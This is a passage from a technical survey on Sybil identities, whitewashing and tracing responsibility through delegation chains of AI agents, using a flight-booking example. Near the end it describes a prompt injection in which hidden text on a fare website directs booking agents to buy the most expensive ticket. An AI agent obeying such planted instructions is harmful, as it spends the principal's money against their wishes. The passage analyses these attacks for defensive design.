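In mobile networks, identities that share a device also move together. Piro, Shields and Levine (2007), in *Detecting the Sybil Attack in Mobile Ad hoc Networks*, showed in simulations that a single node could detect this by listening to traffic. The method also flagged honest people travelling as a group, so the researchers added a check for collisions between transmissions. Separate radios sometimes transmit at the same time and interfere with each other, while a single radio has to take turns among its identities.

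In *Lightweight Distributed Sybil Detection and Whitewashing Mitigation in MANETs Using Mobility Correlation*, Selmane, Baadache and Semchedine (2026) had each node record when its neighbours came into and went out of range. Two identities whose records match for a long time are probably on the same device. To decide how long a match had to be to count as suspicious, they simulated networks without attackers and measured the longest match between honest nodes. In further simulations, the method was up to 99.79% accurate and flagged no honest nodes. It targets invented identities that one device uses at the same time, so it doesn't cover an attacker who spreads them over several devices or uses them one after another.

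These methods don't carry over to agents, because an agent has no antenna or position of its own and one server can hold thousands of connections at once. A service could look for agents that share a network address, keep the same hours or phrase requests alike, but thousands of unrelated customers rent computers from the same cloud company and use the same language model. The false alarm that Piro and colleagues found with people travelling together would be normal among agents, with no collision check to correct it. Similar timing may justify investigating a group of agents, but it is poor evidence that they have one owner.

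Newsome and colleagues also considered checking a node's code, on the assumption that a malicious node must run different code from an honest one. This check can fail for agents too, because a company posing as three independent suppliers can run the same unmodified software as everyone else and deceive others about who owns the agents.

In another of their methods, the network's owner loads each sensor with a random selection of secret keys. In the best version, with 200 keys' worth of storage per sensor, an attacker had to capture about 400 sensors to have a 5% chance of being able to invent identities. Agents could also receive keys in advance, but someone has to decide who gets them, so this is a form of central certification.

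### Computing power and friendship

Resource tests need no special hardware, so a service could start sending puzzles to agents now, but they would work badly because agents' resources are so unequal. Newsome and colleagues rejected tests of computing power and storage for sensors, since an attacker could use a machine several orders of magnitude more powerful. An agent on someone's phone is at a similar disadvantage against one in a data centre, and an attacker can also rent computers just for the duration of a test. A puzzle hard enough to hinder the attacker would exclude the agent on the phone.

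Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) point out in *SybilGuard* that attackers can copy a puzzle meant only for humans onto their own website and have visitors solve it. Such a puzzle would also turn away an honest user's agent for being software.

SybilGuard itself relies on human relationships. It treats identities as points in a graph and joins two of them when the people behind them know and trust each other. An attacker can invent a million identities, but it still has to persuade real people to trust it. Only a few links, called *attack edges*, therefore connect the fake identities to the honest ones. SybilGuard uses this bottleneck as follows:

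1. Each node fixes, at random, which outgoing link a route will take for each link it can arrive on. Two routes that enter an honest node by the same link therefore leave by the same link.
2. Each node traces a route of *w* steps through the graph, starting from itself.
3. A node accepts another only if their routes meet.

Routes from two honest nodes are very likely to meet if the route length *w* is large enough. A fake identity's route must cross an attack edge to reach the honest part of the graph, and all routes that cross the same edge then merge. At any meeting point, a node accepts at most *w* identities whose routes arrive by the same link. With *g* attack edges, a node therefore accepts at most about *g* × *w* fake identities, however many the attacker creates.

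In a simulated network of a million people, *w* was about 2,000, so an attacker who fooled ten people could get up to 20,000 fake identities accepted. That is small compared with a million but would be more than enough to fill a delegation chain. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues later acknowledged that SybilGuard could let in many fakes, and proposed a replacement called SybilLimit.

The method could work for agents if the links are between the people or companies that run them. Links between agents would be useless, since an operator could create them among its own agents in seconds. Even human links may be less reliable than in 2006, because an attacker can now use language models to keep up friendly conversations with thousands of people. Commerce also often takes place between strangers, and the airline in the flight example has no reason to be connected to the traveller through friends.

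### Whitewashing and the price of a new name

*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. The whitewasher needs only one identity at a time, so testing identities simultaneously doesn't catch the practice. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that easy name changes harm honest newcomers as well as the people the whitewasher cheats.

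One model of a community is a repeated game in which players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name.

When names are permanent, a simple rule sustains cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. But if names are free, a cheater can take the payoff of 2, change names and return as an apparent newcomer. All players could respond to a single act of cheating by refusing to cooperate, but then one malicious player or one accidental move would end cooperation for the whole community.

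A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues", with veterans cheating them often enough that nobody gains by starting again under a new name. This protects the veterans, but honest newcomers suffer for offences they didn't commit. As mistakes become rare in a large population, the average payoff approaches 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round, compared with 1 under permanent names. The community loses about 5% of the possible benefit if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 11% if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that, for turnover below 30%, no other stable arrangement does significantly better.

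Ad hoc networks have adopted the same idea. Selmane and colleagues put new nodes on probation, with limited routing privileges and no vote. For agents, it matters a great deal which identity carries the record. A sub-agent that exists for ten seconds is always a newcomer, so if each instance had to go through probation, almost every interaction would be on unfavorable terms. If the record belongs to the operator instead, the operator's reputation, good or bad, carries over when it starts a new agent or restarts the software.

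**Fees and deposits.** A community could instead charge for each new name. Friedman and Resnick show why there may be no single fee that works. Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average, so that a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10, and cheating once gains a player 1 more. Suppose also that wealthy players feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. To deter a wealthy player from cheating and buying a new name, the fee must be at least 100, but a poor player would not pay 100 to get 10. A fee low enough for poor players would not deter wealthy ones. Among agents, a fee per identity would also cost an honest company with a thousand agents a thousand times as much as a fraudster with one.

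A deposit is fairer because an honest player gets it back. But someone has to decide when a player forfeits it, and Friedman and Resnick note that people on the internet often distrust any central authority that might do so. Deposits still work when the players are AI agents, since money is as scarce for an agent's operator as for anyone else. They can also be used to compensate a victim directly. But a deposit that covers a wrong flight booking may be far too small to cover a fraudulent bank transfer.

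### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that a person can obtain only once for a given community. They call it a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. The holder can stay anonymous but can't return under a second one. It works through a *blind signature*, which lets someone sign a document without seeing it:

1. The user creates a new pair of keys, which will serve as the pseudonym.
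2. The user disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to an intermediary in a request signed under their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has not already received an identifier for the community, and signs the disguised key.
4. The user removes the disguise, which leaves the intermediary's valid signature on the original public key.
5. The user shows this signature to other members, who can check it without learning the user's name.

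The intermediary knows that the user has an identifier but not which one. It might guess if the user starts using the identifier immediately, so Friedman and Resnick advise users who care about this to wait a random amount of time before using it.

Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receive one online persona. This is an early version of *proof of personhood*, a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one. They argue that accountability usually fails because people can throw identities away, not because they are anonymous. A party is also a kind of resource test, but a faster computer doesn't help because the resource is a person's body, and everybody has exactly one. As with Douceur's puzzles, the tests must happen at the same time, because a person could attend two parties held on different days.

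An agent can't hold its own proof-of-personhood credential, but a user could attach theirs to every agent they run. A service could then allow a thousand agents from one person while giving them one shared vote, trial offer and record of misconduct. This would have made Moltbook's figures far more informative. It would also stop a user from whitewashing by deleting an agent and registering another.

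The credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is directing the agent today. People may sell or lend theirs, and an attacker who buys a thousand credentials has a thousand valid identities. Business registration could play the same role for companies that run agents, but one owner can register several companies. A blind signature keeps even the intermediary from identifying a user, so members can exclude a dishonest agent's user but can't make that user pay. Compensation requires an accountable pseudonym or a deposit.

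Certification and personhood credentials seem the most promising of these defences for agents, because they limit the number of responsible people and companies without limiting the number of programs. But they again require an authority that everyone accepts. Yu and colleagues add that such an authority is a single point of failure, and that demands for sensitive information may scare people away. A service could reduce these problems by asking for a credential only where the number of separate parties matters.

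### How fake identities dilute blame

Newsome and colleagues observed that an attacker can use Sybil identities to "spread the blame". Detectors make mistakes, so a network may act only after it catches the same node several times. If the network acts on the fifth offence, an attacker with 20 identities can commit 80 offences, four under each, without penalty. If the attacker loses an identity, it creates another.

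Fake identities can also reduce what an attacker pays. Suppose a delegation chain of three nodes causes a loss of €90, and a rule divides losses equally among the nodes in the chain. Each owes €30. Now one node inserts two identities that have no money and pretends to delegate through them. The chain appears to have five nodes, so each owes €18. The node that created the fakes and the two honest nodes pay their shares, but the €36 owed by the fakes goes unpaid. In general, with *n* real nodes, *k* fakes and a loss *L*, the creator pays *L*/(*n* + *k*), and *kL*/(*n* + *k*) of the victim's loss goes uncompensated. With seven fakes, the creator would pay €9 and the victim would be left €63 short.

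One remedy is to hold whoever creates an identity responsible for it. Either the creator could bear the shares of all its identities, or the rule could count those identities as one party with one share.

| Rule | Creator pays | Each of the other two pays | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no fakes | €30 | €30 | €0 |
| Equal shares, two penniless fakes | €18 | €18 | €36 |
| Creator pays every share of its identities | €54 | €18 | €0 |
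| All identities of one creator count as one party | €30 | €30 | €0 |

Making the creator pay every share deters fakes, because two of them raise its bill from €30 to €54. But the same rule penalises an honest agency that splits a job between two sub-agents and records them, since it would save €24 by leaving them out of the log. Counting one share per party removes the incentive both to invent sub-agents and to hide real ones, because the agency owes €30 whether it lists two sub-agents or none.

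Either version requires evidence of who created each identity, which an attacker hides. Deposits would partly avoid this problem. If every identity in the chain had to deposit €30 beforehand, the two fakes' shares would come out of the creator's own money, and the creator would pay €54 in total even if nobody discovered the connection. This works only if the deposits are large enough to cover the loss.

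Searching for the guilty node instead of splitting the loss equally doesn't solve the problem by itself. The dishonest node could have one of its fakes make the harmful change, such as removing the word "cheap" from the flight request. Investigators would then correctly trace the change to the fake, and the victim would have a claim for the full €90 against an identity with no money. A court that divided the loss among the remaining parties by number of nodes would still have to establish how many of those nodes were real.

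### Paying relays that can invent hops

Fake hops can also increase what a relay earns. *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) begins with a 2009 contest to find ten weather balloons that a US defence agency had placed around the country. The winning team offered $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. This gave people a reason to spread the word, but a participant could also recruit a fake identity and report the balloon under that name. They would collect $2,000 as the finder and $1,000 as the finder's recruiter, and their real recruiter's reward would fall from $1,000 to $500.

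Babaioff and colleagues studied the same problem in Bitcoin. Computers in the network compete to process a payment and earn its fee, so an operator whose computer receives a payment has a reason not to forward it. The network could reward operators for forwarding payments, but they might then add fake hops to collect more. Each computer signs the payment when forwarding it, so later operators can't remove earlier names from the chain, but they can still add extra names of their own.

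Their solution fixes the total reward and limits the chain to *H* names. Let the relay payment be β and the ordinary processing fee be 1. If the computer that processes the payment is in position *l*, and *l* is at most *H*, it gets 1 + (*H* − *l* + 1)β and every earlier name gets β, so the total is always 1 + *H*β. If *l* is greater than *H*, nobody gets anything.

When *H* = 5 and β = 1, the last computer in a chain of three gets 4 for processing the payment, and the two before it get 1 each. If the second adds one fake name, it gets 2 and the last gets 3. The last computer gains nothing by adding a fake name, because it would get 3 for processing and 1 for the fake, still 4 in total. But the second computer's fake name also uses up one of the five places, so news of the payment travels one step less below it. If every computer informs three others, this cuts the number of computers below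 it that hear of the payment by almost two thirds, and its chance of earning anything as a relay falls with it.

Whether a computer gains by adding the name depends on how many others know of the payment. If few do, it does best to keep the payment quiet, but if many do, it does better to inform as many computers as possible and hope that one of them wins. Babaioff and colleagues proved that, under a combined version of their scheme, if the payment starts from at least 14 computers, the only strategies certain to survive as players successively discard their inferior options are to pass the payment on and add no fakes. The expected total reward is at most three times the ordinary fee. They also proved that once the network is at least three levels deep, no scheme can make passing the payment on without fakes the best choice for all of the first three levels regardless of what everyone else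 does.

This result only partly carries over to delegating agents. The proof depends on Bitcoin's relays competing for the same fee, which discourages fake names, but a booking agent normally hands a task to just one other agent and waits for the result. The danger of paying per hop does carry over. If a user's agent pays €5 to every agent that appears in the chain, the agency can add two fakes to collect another €10 and reduce its share of any loss. The user's agent can avoid the extra payment by agreeing on a fixed price with the agency. If the agency pays its own suppliers out of that price, fake hops only move its money between its own accounts.

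## Tracing a request back to its origin

*Origin attribution* means using evidence to establish which principal's request started a delegation chain. Limiting fake identities makes it harder for one party to pose as many, but it doesn't show whose request led to a particular booking.

Tracing a request to its origin is separate from proving that it was permitted. A genuine token that lets its holder spend up to €3,000 on a flight would cover the business-class ticket without showing who originally requested it. Conversely, the airline may have proof of which traveller started the request, but no proof that the traveller agreed to pay more than €300. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Agents* that recent work on delegation covers who may act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely an open problem. An accountable pseudonym is enough to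 establish the origin.

### How networks traced packets

The sender of an internet packet fills in the source address, so an attacker can forge it. In *Practical Network Support for IP Traceback* (2000), Savage, Wetherall and colleagues looked for a way to trace denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer with traffic. The simplest method they considered was to have every router append its address to each packet, so a single packet would contain the whole route. They rejected it because routers have almost no time for each packet, a packet may lack room for a route of unknown length, and an attacker can fill whatever room there is with false addresses.

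They proposed sampling the route instead, a technique known as *probabilistic packet marking*:

1. Each router decides at random, with probability *p*, whether to mark a packet. If it does, it writes its address in a "start" field and sets a distance counter to zero.
2. If the next router doesn't mark the packet itself, it sees the zero and writes its own address in an "end" field. The packet now names one link of the route.
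3. Every router that doesn't mark the packet adds one to the distance.
4. The victim collects marked packets, sorts the links by distance and joins them into a route.

Later routers can overwrite earlier marks. A mark from a router *d* hops away reaches the victim only if that router makes it and the *d* − 1 routers after it leave it alone, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*d*−1</sup>. The average number of packets the victim needs for the whole route is at most about

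ln(*d*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*d*−1</sup>).

The formula includes ln(*d*) because the victim receives many duplicates while waiting for the last missing link. With ten hops and *p* = 0.1, a mark from the furthest router arrives on 0.1 × 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 3.9%, of packets, and the formula gives 2.30/0.0387, or about 59 packets. Savage and colleagues give 75 because they include a small constant that the formula omits. The marks take up 72 bits, which packets of the time had no room for, so the researchers split each mark into eight fragments and reused an existing 16-bit field. Splitting the marks raised the average to just under 1,300 packets with *p* = 1/25, which many attacks send within seconds.

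Sampling can't trace a single delegated task. With a marking probability of *p* = 0.1 and ten hops, a packet has a 35% chance of arriving unmarked, and otherwise it carries a mark identifying only one of the ten links. A higher *p* doesn't help, because if every router marks every packet, only the last router's mark survives. The traveller could repeat the booking 59 times to collect more marks, but that would mean buying 59 tickets. The agency might also use a different supplier each time, whereas the method relies on a fairly stable route. Tracing a task through a chain of agents therefore requires a record of every task at every hop.

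Most of the objections to recording the full route are weaker for agents. An agent that waits a second or more for a language model can spare a few milliseconds and a few hundred bytes for a record. An attacker can still write false entries, so the records need signatures or something similar.

*Efficient, Reliable and Secure Distributed Protocols for MANETs* (Reidt, 2009) describes a scheme for authenticating the route a packet takes through an ad hoc network. Each node shares a secret key with the destination and computes a short tag from this key, the message and the identity of the previous node. It then mixes its tag into the one already on the packet, replaces that tag with its own, or leaves it unchanged. The choice looks random to everyone except the destination, which can work out what each node should have done. If the final tag doesn't match the expected route, the destination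 tries other possible routes until one fits.

A four-bit tag matches by chance one time in sixteen, so the destination needs many packets for a reliable result. Longer tags would solve that problem for agents, but the method also requires all the nodes to have handled the same message, because the destination checks every node's tag against the message it received. Agents rewrite tasks, so a record made by the agency's agent would have to cover both the text it received and the text it sent.

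Savage and colleagues tried only to find the machines that sent the attack traffic. They considered it an open problem to find the person responsible, because an attacker can "launder" the origin by having other machines send the packets, much as call forwarding can hide a caller. Agents in a delegation chain normally act through intermediaries.

### Impersonation and delegation in access tokens

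OAuth is the permission system behind most "Allow" buttons on the web, and an *authorization server* issues its access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) describes how a program can swap one token for another that suits the next service it has to call. Engineers usually call this adopted internet standard RFC 8693.

The standard distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. Under impersonation, the agency's agent gets a token that names only the traveller. The airline can't tell the two apart, so if the agent books business class, the airline's log will show that the traveller did. Under delegation, the token names the traveller as its subject and the agent as the *actor*, the party that is acting for the subject. A token can also list earlier actors by nesting one `act` entry inside another:

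```
{
  "sub": "traveller",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travellers-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "flights:book"
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent that is acting now, and the inner one names the agent that delegated to it. If the airline trusts the server that signed this token, the airline can identify the origin of the request and both agents.

The standard leaves several gaps, however. The server decides whether to issue such a token, and it compiles the list of actors without proof from them that they delegated. An IETF draft on actor chains notes that the earlier actors are "informational only", so a service may log them but should not base its access decisions on them. Jones also specifies that an exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one, so if the traveller cancels the permission they gave their own agent, the agency's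 token may keep working.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also has no common rules for preserving and checking the list over several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, three for chains that are merely declared and three for chains that a recipient can verify. Within each group, the sets differ in whether the recipient sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. The partial versions would let the booking agency keep its suppliers confidential.

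### Signing each handover

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, a draft from June 2026, propose adding a signed record of each handover to the token. The new field, `delegation_chain`, is a list of records with the most recent first. With shortened identifiers, the record for the first handover in the flight example could look like this:

```
{
  "delegator_id": "travellers-agent",
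  "delegatee_id": "agency-agent",
  "delegation_timestamp": 1796464800,
  "scope": "flights:book:economy",
  "operation_summary": "Book a cheap flight",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}
```

It would come about as follows:

1. The traveller authorises their own agent in the usual way. This first token contains no delegation records.
2. The traveller's agent asks the authorization server for a token for the agency's agent, and states what that agent may do.
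3. The server may first ask the traveller to approve. The draft recommends this when the agent is new to the user, when the task is risky, such as a payment, or when the token will go to another organisation's systems.
4. The server checks that the new permission is no broader than the old one, which is the narrowing known as attenuation. It then signs the record and issues the token.
5. The airline checks the signatures, and checks that each record's delegator is the party that received the task in the record before. It also checks that permissions never grew along the way and that the agent presenting the token is the one named in the latest record.

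The server's signature (`as_signature`) is mandatory, but the delegating agent's is only recommended. If only the server signs, a compromised server can invent a handover, and the delegating agent can deny a real one. If both sign, the server can't invent a handover alone, and the agent can't deny one alone.

The travel agency and the airline probably use different authorization servers. The draft has the first server issue a signed grant, which the second server checks and exchanges for its own token. The second server may re-sign the earlier records, so the airline needs only that server's key. But re-signing removes the first server's signatures, so the airline has to trust the second server to have copied the history faithfully. The delegating agents' signatures would remain after re-signing, which is a good reason to require them across company boundaries.

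Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so a chain of five hops, the draft's recommended maximum, adds 2.5 to 5 kilobytes. Many web servers limit a request's headers to 8 kilobytes in total. A token can link to the chain instead, but the airline then has to fetch the chain from the server. The draft also covers only linear chains. If the agency's agent combined the work of two sub-agents that had both received their tasks from the same source, the format could not represent this.

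### Recording a person's authorisation

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) is designed to let anyone check a delegation chain without contacting a server. Dalugoda (2026) describes the protocol in *HDP* on behalf of Helixar, the company that develops it. An HDP token begins with a person's authorisation, which records who they are, a plain-language description of what they want, which tools and data the agents may use, and optionally how many hops the chain may have. An issuer signs the authorisation together with an identifier for the current session.

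Each handover adds a numbered entry with the agent's name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on entry *n* covers the issuer's original signature, all the earlier entries with their signatures, and the new entry. If anyone changes the first entry, its signature and every later one fail verification.

A recipient makes seven checks in order: the protocol version, the expiry time, the original signature, the numbering of the entries, the signature on each entry, the number of hops, and whether the token belongs to the current session. The checks require only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock. Dalugoda estimates that checking a ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds and that the token is about four to eight kilobytes.

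The current version has a serious weakness for attribution because the issuer's key signs every entry. The signature on the agency's entry proves that the issuer recorded the handover, but not that the agency's agent took part in it. If agents hold the issuer's key to add entries themselves, any of them can forge the entire chain. If they don't, they have to contact the issuer at every hop, so only checking the chain works offline. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version.

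HDP also has a trade-off between privacy and proof. An agent can remove the traveller's details before passing the token on, but the original signature then no longer matches, so the token is useful only as an audit note. The issuer can avoid this by identifying the traveller with a pseudonym from the start.

### Getting both sides to sign

Even if every agent has its own key, someone may steal one. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examined what a thief could then do. They separate evidence of what an agent produced from evidence of who delegated to it. For the output, the operator's software signs a hash of exactly what the agent released. The agent itself never holds the key, so a manipulated agent can't sign a false record of its own output. For the delegation, they compared three structures:

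- In a **signed list**, each record contains a hash of the record before it, and the operator that received the task signs the new record.
- In a **Merkle chain**, each record contains one hash that summarises all the earlier records. This makes it possible to prove that one particular record is in the chain without showing the others. The receiving operator again signs alone.
- In a **co-signed graph**, the operator that delegated the task and the operator that received it both sign the link between their records.

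Suppose a thief steals a small travel supplier's key and wants to make it look as if a well-known booking agency delegated a task to that supplier. With the signed list or the Merkle chain, the thief takes a genuine record from the agency, computes its hash and signs a new record that points to it. The verifier accepts the forgery because neither structure requires the agency's consent to the new link. The co-signed graph requires that consent, so the verifier rejects the link. If the thief also has the agency's key, all three structures fail.

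Checking a chain of depth five on a laptop took 24.3 microseconds on average for the signed list, 72.7 for the Merkle chain and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. The graph takes about twenty times as long as the list, but still only half a millisecond. Liu and Yu also ran a complete workflow in which one agent found another through the A2A protocol, and the second agent called a tool and wrote an answer with a language model. This took 770.8 milliseconds on average without any evidence, 826.2 with the signed list and 813.1 with the co-signed graph. The language model accounted for most of that time. Since the graph is slower to check than the list, its lower total is probably noise from running only 30 tasks per condition.

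In the same workflow, the verifier accepted a forged link under the signed list and rejected it under the co-signed graph. Liu and Yu also altered valid chains in 27,000 ways, and the verifier rejected every one. This test shows that the verifier makes the checks it is supposed to make, but the test can't rule out attacks that nobody thought to try.

The main drawback of co-signing is that the delegating operator has to be online and willing to sign at every handover. If it doesn't answer, the delegation fails. Liu and Yu therefore recommend the signed list within one organisation and the co-signed graph between organisations. The verifier also needs a list of operators' keys, and somebody has to control who is added to it, because open registration would allow Sybil attacks.

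### When a relay cheats or lacks support

The designs differ in how they handle a relay that hides its predecessors, two neighbours that collude, and a participant that doesn't use the scheme.

| Design | Who signs | A relay drops its predecessors | Two neighbours collude | One hop lacks support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` | Authorization server | The relay can't edit a signed token, but the next server may omit earlier actors | They can hide a helper | Earlier actors may vanish |
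| `delegation_chain` | Server; delegating agent optionally | The token's signature fails | They can hide a helper or misdescribe the task | The chain may vanish and the request look direct |
| HDP, current version | Issuer | Verifier detects a gap, but not a chain cut short at the end | They can get the issuer to record a false summary | The hop is missing but the numbering looks complete |
| Signed list or Merkle chain | Receiving operator | Verifier detects missing records | They can invent a link, as the receiver can alone | The next operator can link past the missing hop |
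| Co-signed graph | Both operators | Verifier detects missing records | They can invent a link | The handover fails |

HDP has a problem with shortened chains because later signatures protect earlier entries, but nothing protects the last one. An agent that receives a token with three entries can delete the last two, and the first remains valid. It can also delete all three, because the issuer signed the token with an empty chain. The traveller's authorisation survives, so the request can still be traced to its origin, but the record of the deleted intermediaries is lost. None of the seven checks compares the chain with the agent that presents it. Liu and Yu avoid this problem by including the chain's depth in each signed record, so a verifier notices when records are missing.

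Colluding neighbours can mislead the verifier in every design. In `delegation_chain`, for example, the agent that presents the token must be the one named in the latest record, but that agent can secretly pass the work to another and present the result as its own. One operator with two identities can do the same without an accomplice. Co-signing therefore protects honest operators from having their names misused, but it doesn't stop a dishonest operator from inventing hops of its own.

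A relay can also avoid all of these checks by starting a new chain. The agency's agent could discard the traveller's token and book through the agency's own account. The airline would then receive a valid request with the agency as its origin. This is sometimes accurate, since agencies buy tickets to resell, but the airline can't tell from the token whether a traveller requested the purchase.

Systems that don't support tracing may be a more common problem than cheating, at least at first. Savage and colleagues designed packet marking so that companies could adopt it one router at a time and the victim could link whichever routers took part. Tokens work less well under partial adoption. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that current standards have no consistent way to describe delegated actors or to signal that a system supports such descriptions. In Liu and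 colleagues' draft, a token issued on a user's direct authorisation also has no delegation records, so if one server drops the records, the airline may conclude that the traveller dealt directly with the agency's agent. A mandatory marker for delegated tokens would make the loss visible. The co-signed graph avoids the mistake by blocking the handover, which protects the evidence but leaves the traveller without a ticket.

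### Separate records that an auditor joins

All of these tokens travel with the request. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, by contrast, the user's system, each agent and each service keep most of the evidence in their own records, which are joined afterwards. Every record contains a *trace identifier*, which is the same for the whole task, and a *parent identifier*, which points to the event that led to the recorded one.

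For the flight booking, the records could be as follows:

1. The traveller's system records the request for a cheap flight.
2. The traveller's agent records that it delegated the booking to the agency's agent, with what limits and until when.
3. The agency's agent records its own delegation to the airline's agent, with a pointer to the record before.
4. The airline's system records the request as it arrived, which was for a non-cancellable business-class ticket.

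An auditor collects all the records with the same trace identifier and follows the parent identifiers from the ticket back to the traveller. The auditor can then start looking for the party at fault by comparing what each party received with what it passed on. Other records cover changes in permission, such as an approval the traveller gave halfway through. By putting these in order, the auditor can work out what each agent was allowed to do when it acted.

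The airline's record is particularly useful because it describes the request that arrived, whatever the agency's agent claims to have sent. Kühlewind and Birkholz don't trust agents' accounts of themselves and recommend that an independent service store and sign the records. Two optional measures strengthen the records. *Attestation* provides evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when it made a record. A *transparency log* is a public or shared list that parties can add entries to, but nobody can remove them. The log issues a receipt for each record, so the agency can't later deny that the record existed or show different versions to different auditors.

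Savage and colleagues considered a similar approach for networks, in which routers would log the packets that passed through them. Investigators could then trace an attack long after it ended, but Savage and colleagues objected that the logs would need enormous storage and that different companies' databases would be hard to combine. Storage is a smaller problem for agents, which handle far fewer tasks than a router handles packets. Combining databases is still hard, so the architecture depends on every party using the same identifiers.

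One advantage over tokens is that the trace can continue past a participant that doesn't support the architecture. If the agency keeps no records but forwards the trace identifier, the auditor can still match the traveller's records with the airline's and see the gap between them. If the agency drops the identifier, the auditor has to match the records by time, price and passenger name. The architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in every role colluding.

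The trace identifier poses the same tracking risk as a shared agent ID, and the list of agents also reveals who works with whom. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest putting only a hash of a conversation in the transparency log, encrypting identifiers so that only the auditor can read them, and replacing the list of agents with a meaningless code at a company's boundary. Even the hash still reveals that an interaction took place and when.

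### Measuring how much of a chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a system's records support attribution. Both concern the chain of responsibility for an action, counted from the party that carried it out back to the principal. The first, *Attribution Completeness*, is the fraction of relevant actions for which the whole chain is recoverable:

AC = (actions with a complete chain) / (all relevant actions).

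The second, *Attribution Chain Depth*, is the average number of parties that an auditor can recover per action:

ACD = (total parties recovered) / (all relevant actions).

The auditor has to work backwards from the final node without skipping anyone, so a party counts only if every party between it and the action is also known. In the flight example, the full chain has four parties: the airline's agent, the agency's agent, the traveller's agent and the traveller. Take three bookings:

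- For one booking, all the records survive, and the auditor recovers four parties.
- For another, the link from the traveller's agent to the traveller is missing, and the auditor recovers three.
- For the last, only the agency's records are missing. The auditor recovers one party, the airline's agent, even though the traveller's own records are intact.

Completeness is 1/3 and depth is (4 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 2.7. A gap next to the final node puts three parties out of the auditor's reach, compared with one for a gap at the far end. The records closest to the action are therefore the most valuable under these measures. The measures somewhat underrate the architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz, where a shared trace identifier might lead the auditor straight to the traveller despite the gap.

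Neither measure is sufficient alone. A depth of 2.7 is good if most chains have three parties and poor if they have six. Completeness gives every relevant action equal weight, so a system that traces 99 fare searches and loses track of the one payment scores 99%. Calculating either measure also requires the true chain, which an investigator usually doesn't know. The measures are more useful for testing a system with staged tasks before companies rely on it.

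Evidence from Nian and colleagues suggests that the hard part is tracing a request to the far end of the chain. They describe Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and keeps a signed log. It added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds per call, but its records identify the session and the agent that made the call, not the full chain of parties behind it.

One method is designed for cases where the logs are missing altogether. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key, so an auditor who has the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text's tokens (the small units in which language models write) to the right agent. With all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 21–24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.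 The method can help identify which agent wrote a passage, but it gives no evidence of who asked for it.

### What a valid chain cannot show

If every signature in the flight example is valid and the records are complete, the airline can prove that the request came from the traveller through two named agents, but it can't prove that the traveller wanted this ticket.

Part of the problem is that a signature covers words, not their meaning. HDP stores the traveller's request in ordinary language, but Dalugoda leaves other software to judge whether an action fits the request. If the agency's agent takes "cheap" to mean cheap for business class, it can honestly record and sign that interpretation. A chain can prevent such mistakes only where the traveller's wishes are in a form a program can check. A limit of €300 or a permission for economy class would have stopped the booking, and Liu and colleagues'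 records can include such limits. But someone has to translate "cheap" into a number first, and an agent may get that wrong too.

An agent may also have followed someone else's instructions. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent is likely to read, such as a web page or an email. A fare website might contain a hidden instruction for booking agents to choose the most expensive ticket. If the agency's agent obeys, it still has valid permission from the traveller, and its operator's software still signs the result. Liu and Yu acknowledge that their evidence would accurately record the output the attacker wanted.

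Provenance records help against some injections. If hidden text leads an agent to act outside any delegated task, the action has no valid chain, and a service that requires one can reject it. Dalugoda concedes that the protocol can't detect the harder case, in which a legitimate agent records a genuine handover with a misleading summary. To find out what influenced the agent, an investigator needs to know what it read, which Kühlewind and Birkholz's records can include. But the website's owner is not a party to the delegation, so an auditor who follows only the chain would trace the booking to the traveller and miss the owner, who caused it.

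## Finding which intermediary altered or dropped the task

In the flight example, a valid chain of signatures can link the business-class ticket back to the traveller without showing who turned "cheap" into "business class". The traveller's agent may have left the word out, the agency's agent may have misread it, or the airline's agent may have ignored it. *Relay accountability* means being able to tell which intermediary altered, dropped or mishandled a task. Signed records of each handover help, but someone still has to judge whether each party acted correctly on what it received.

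Engineers of ad hoc networks began with an easier version of the problem, in which a relay agrees to forward packets and then drops them. The relay may be overloaded, broken, malicious or saving its battery. Using only nodes that the network's members already trust would exclude unknown nodes that work properly, and trusted nodes can still fail or be compromised. The alternative is to let unknown nodes take part and monitor what they do.

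### Listening to the next node

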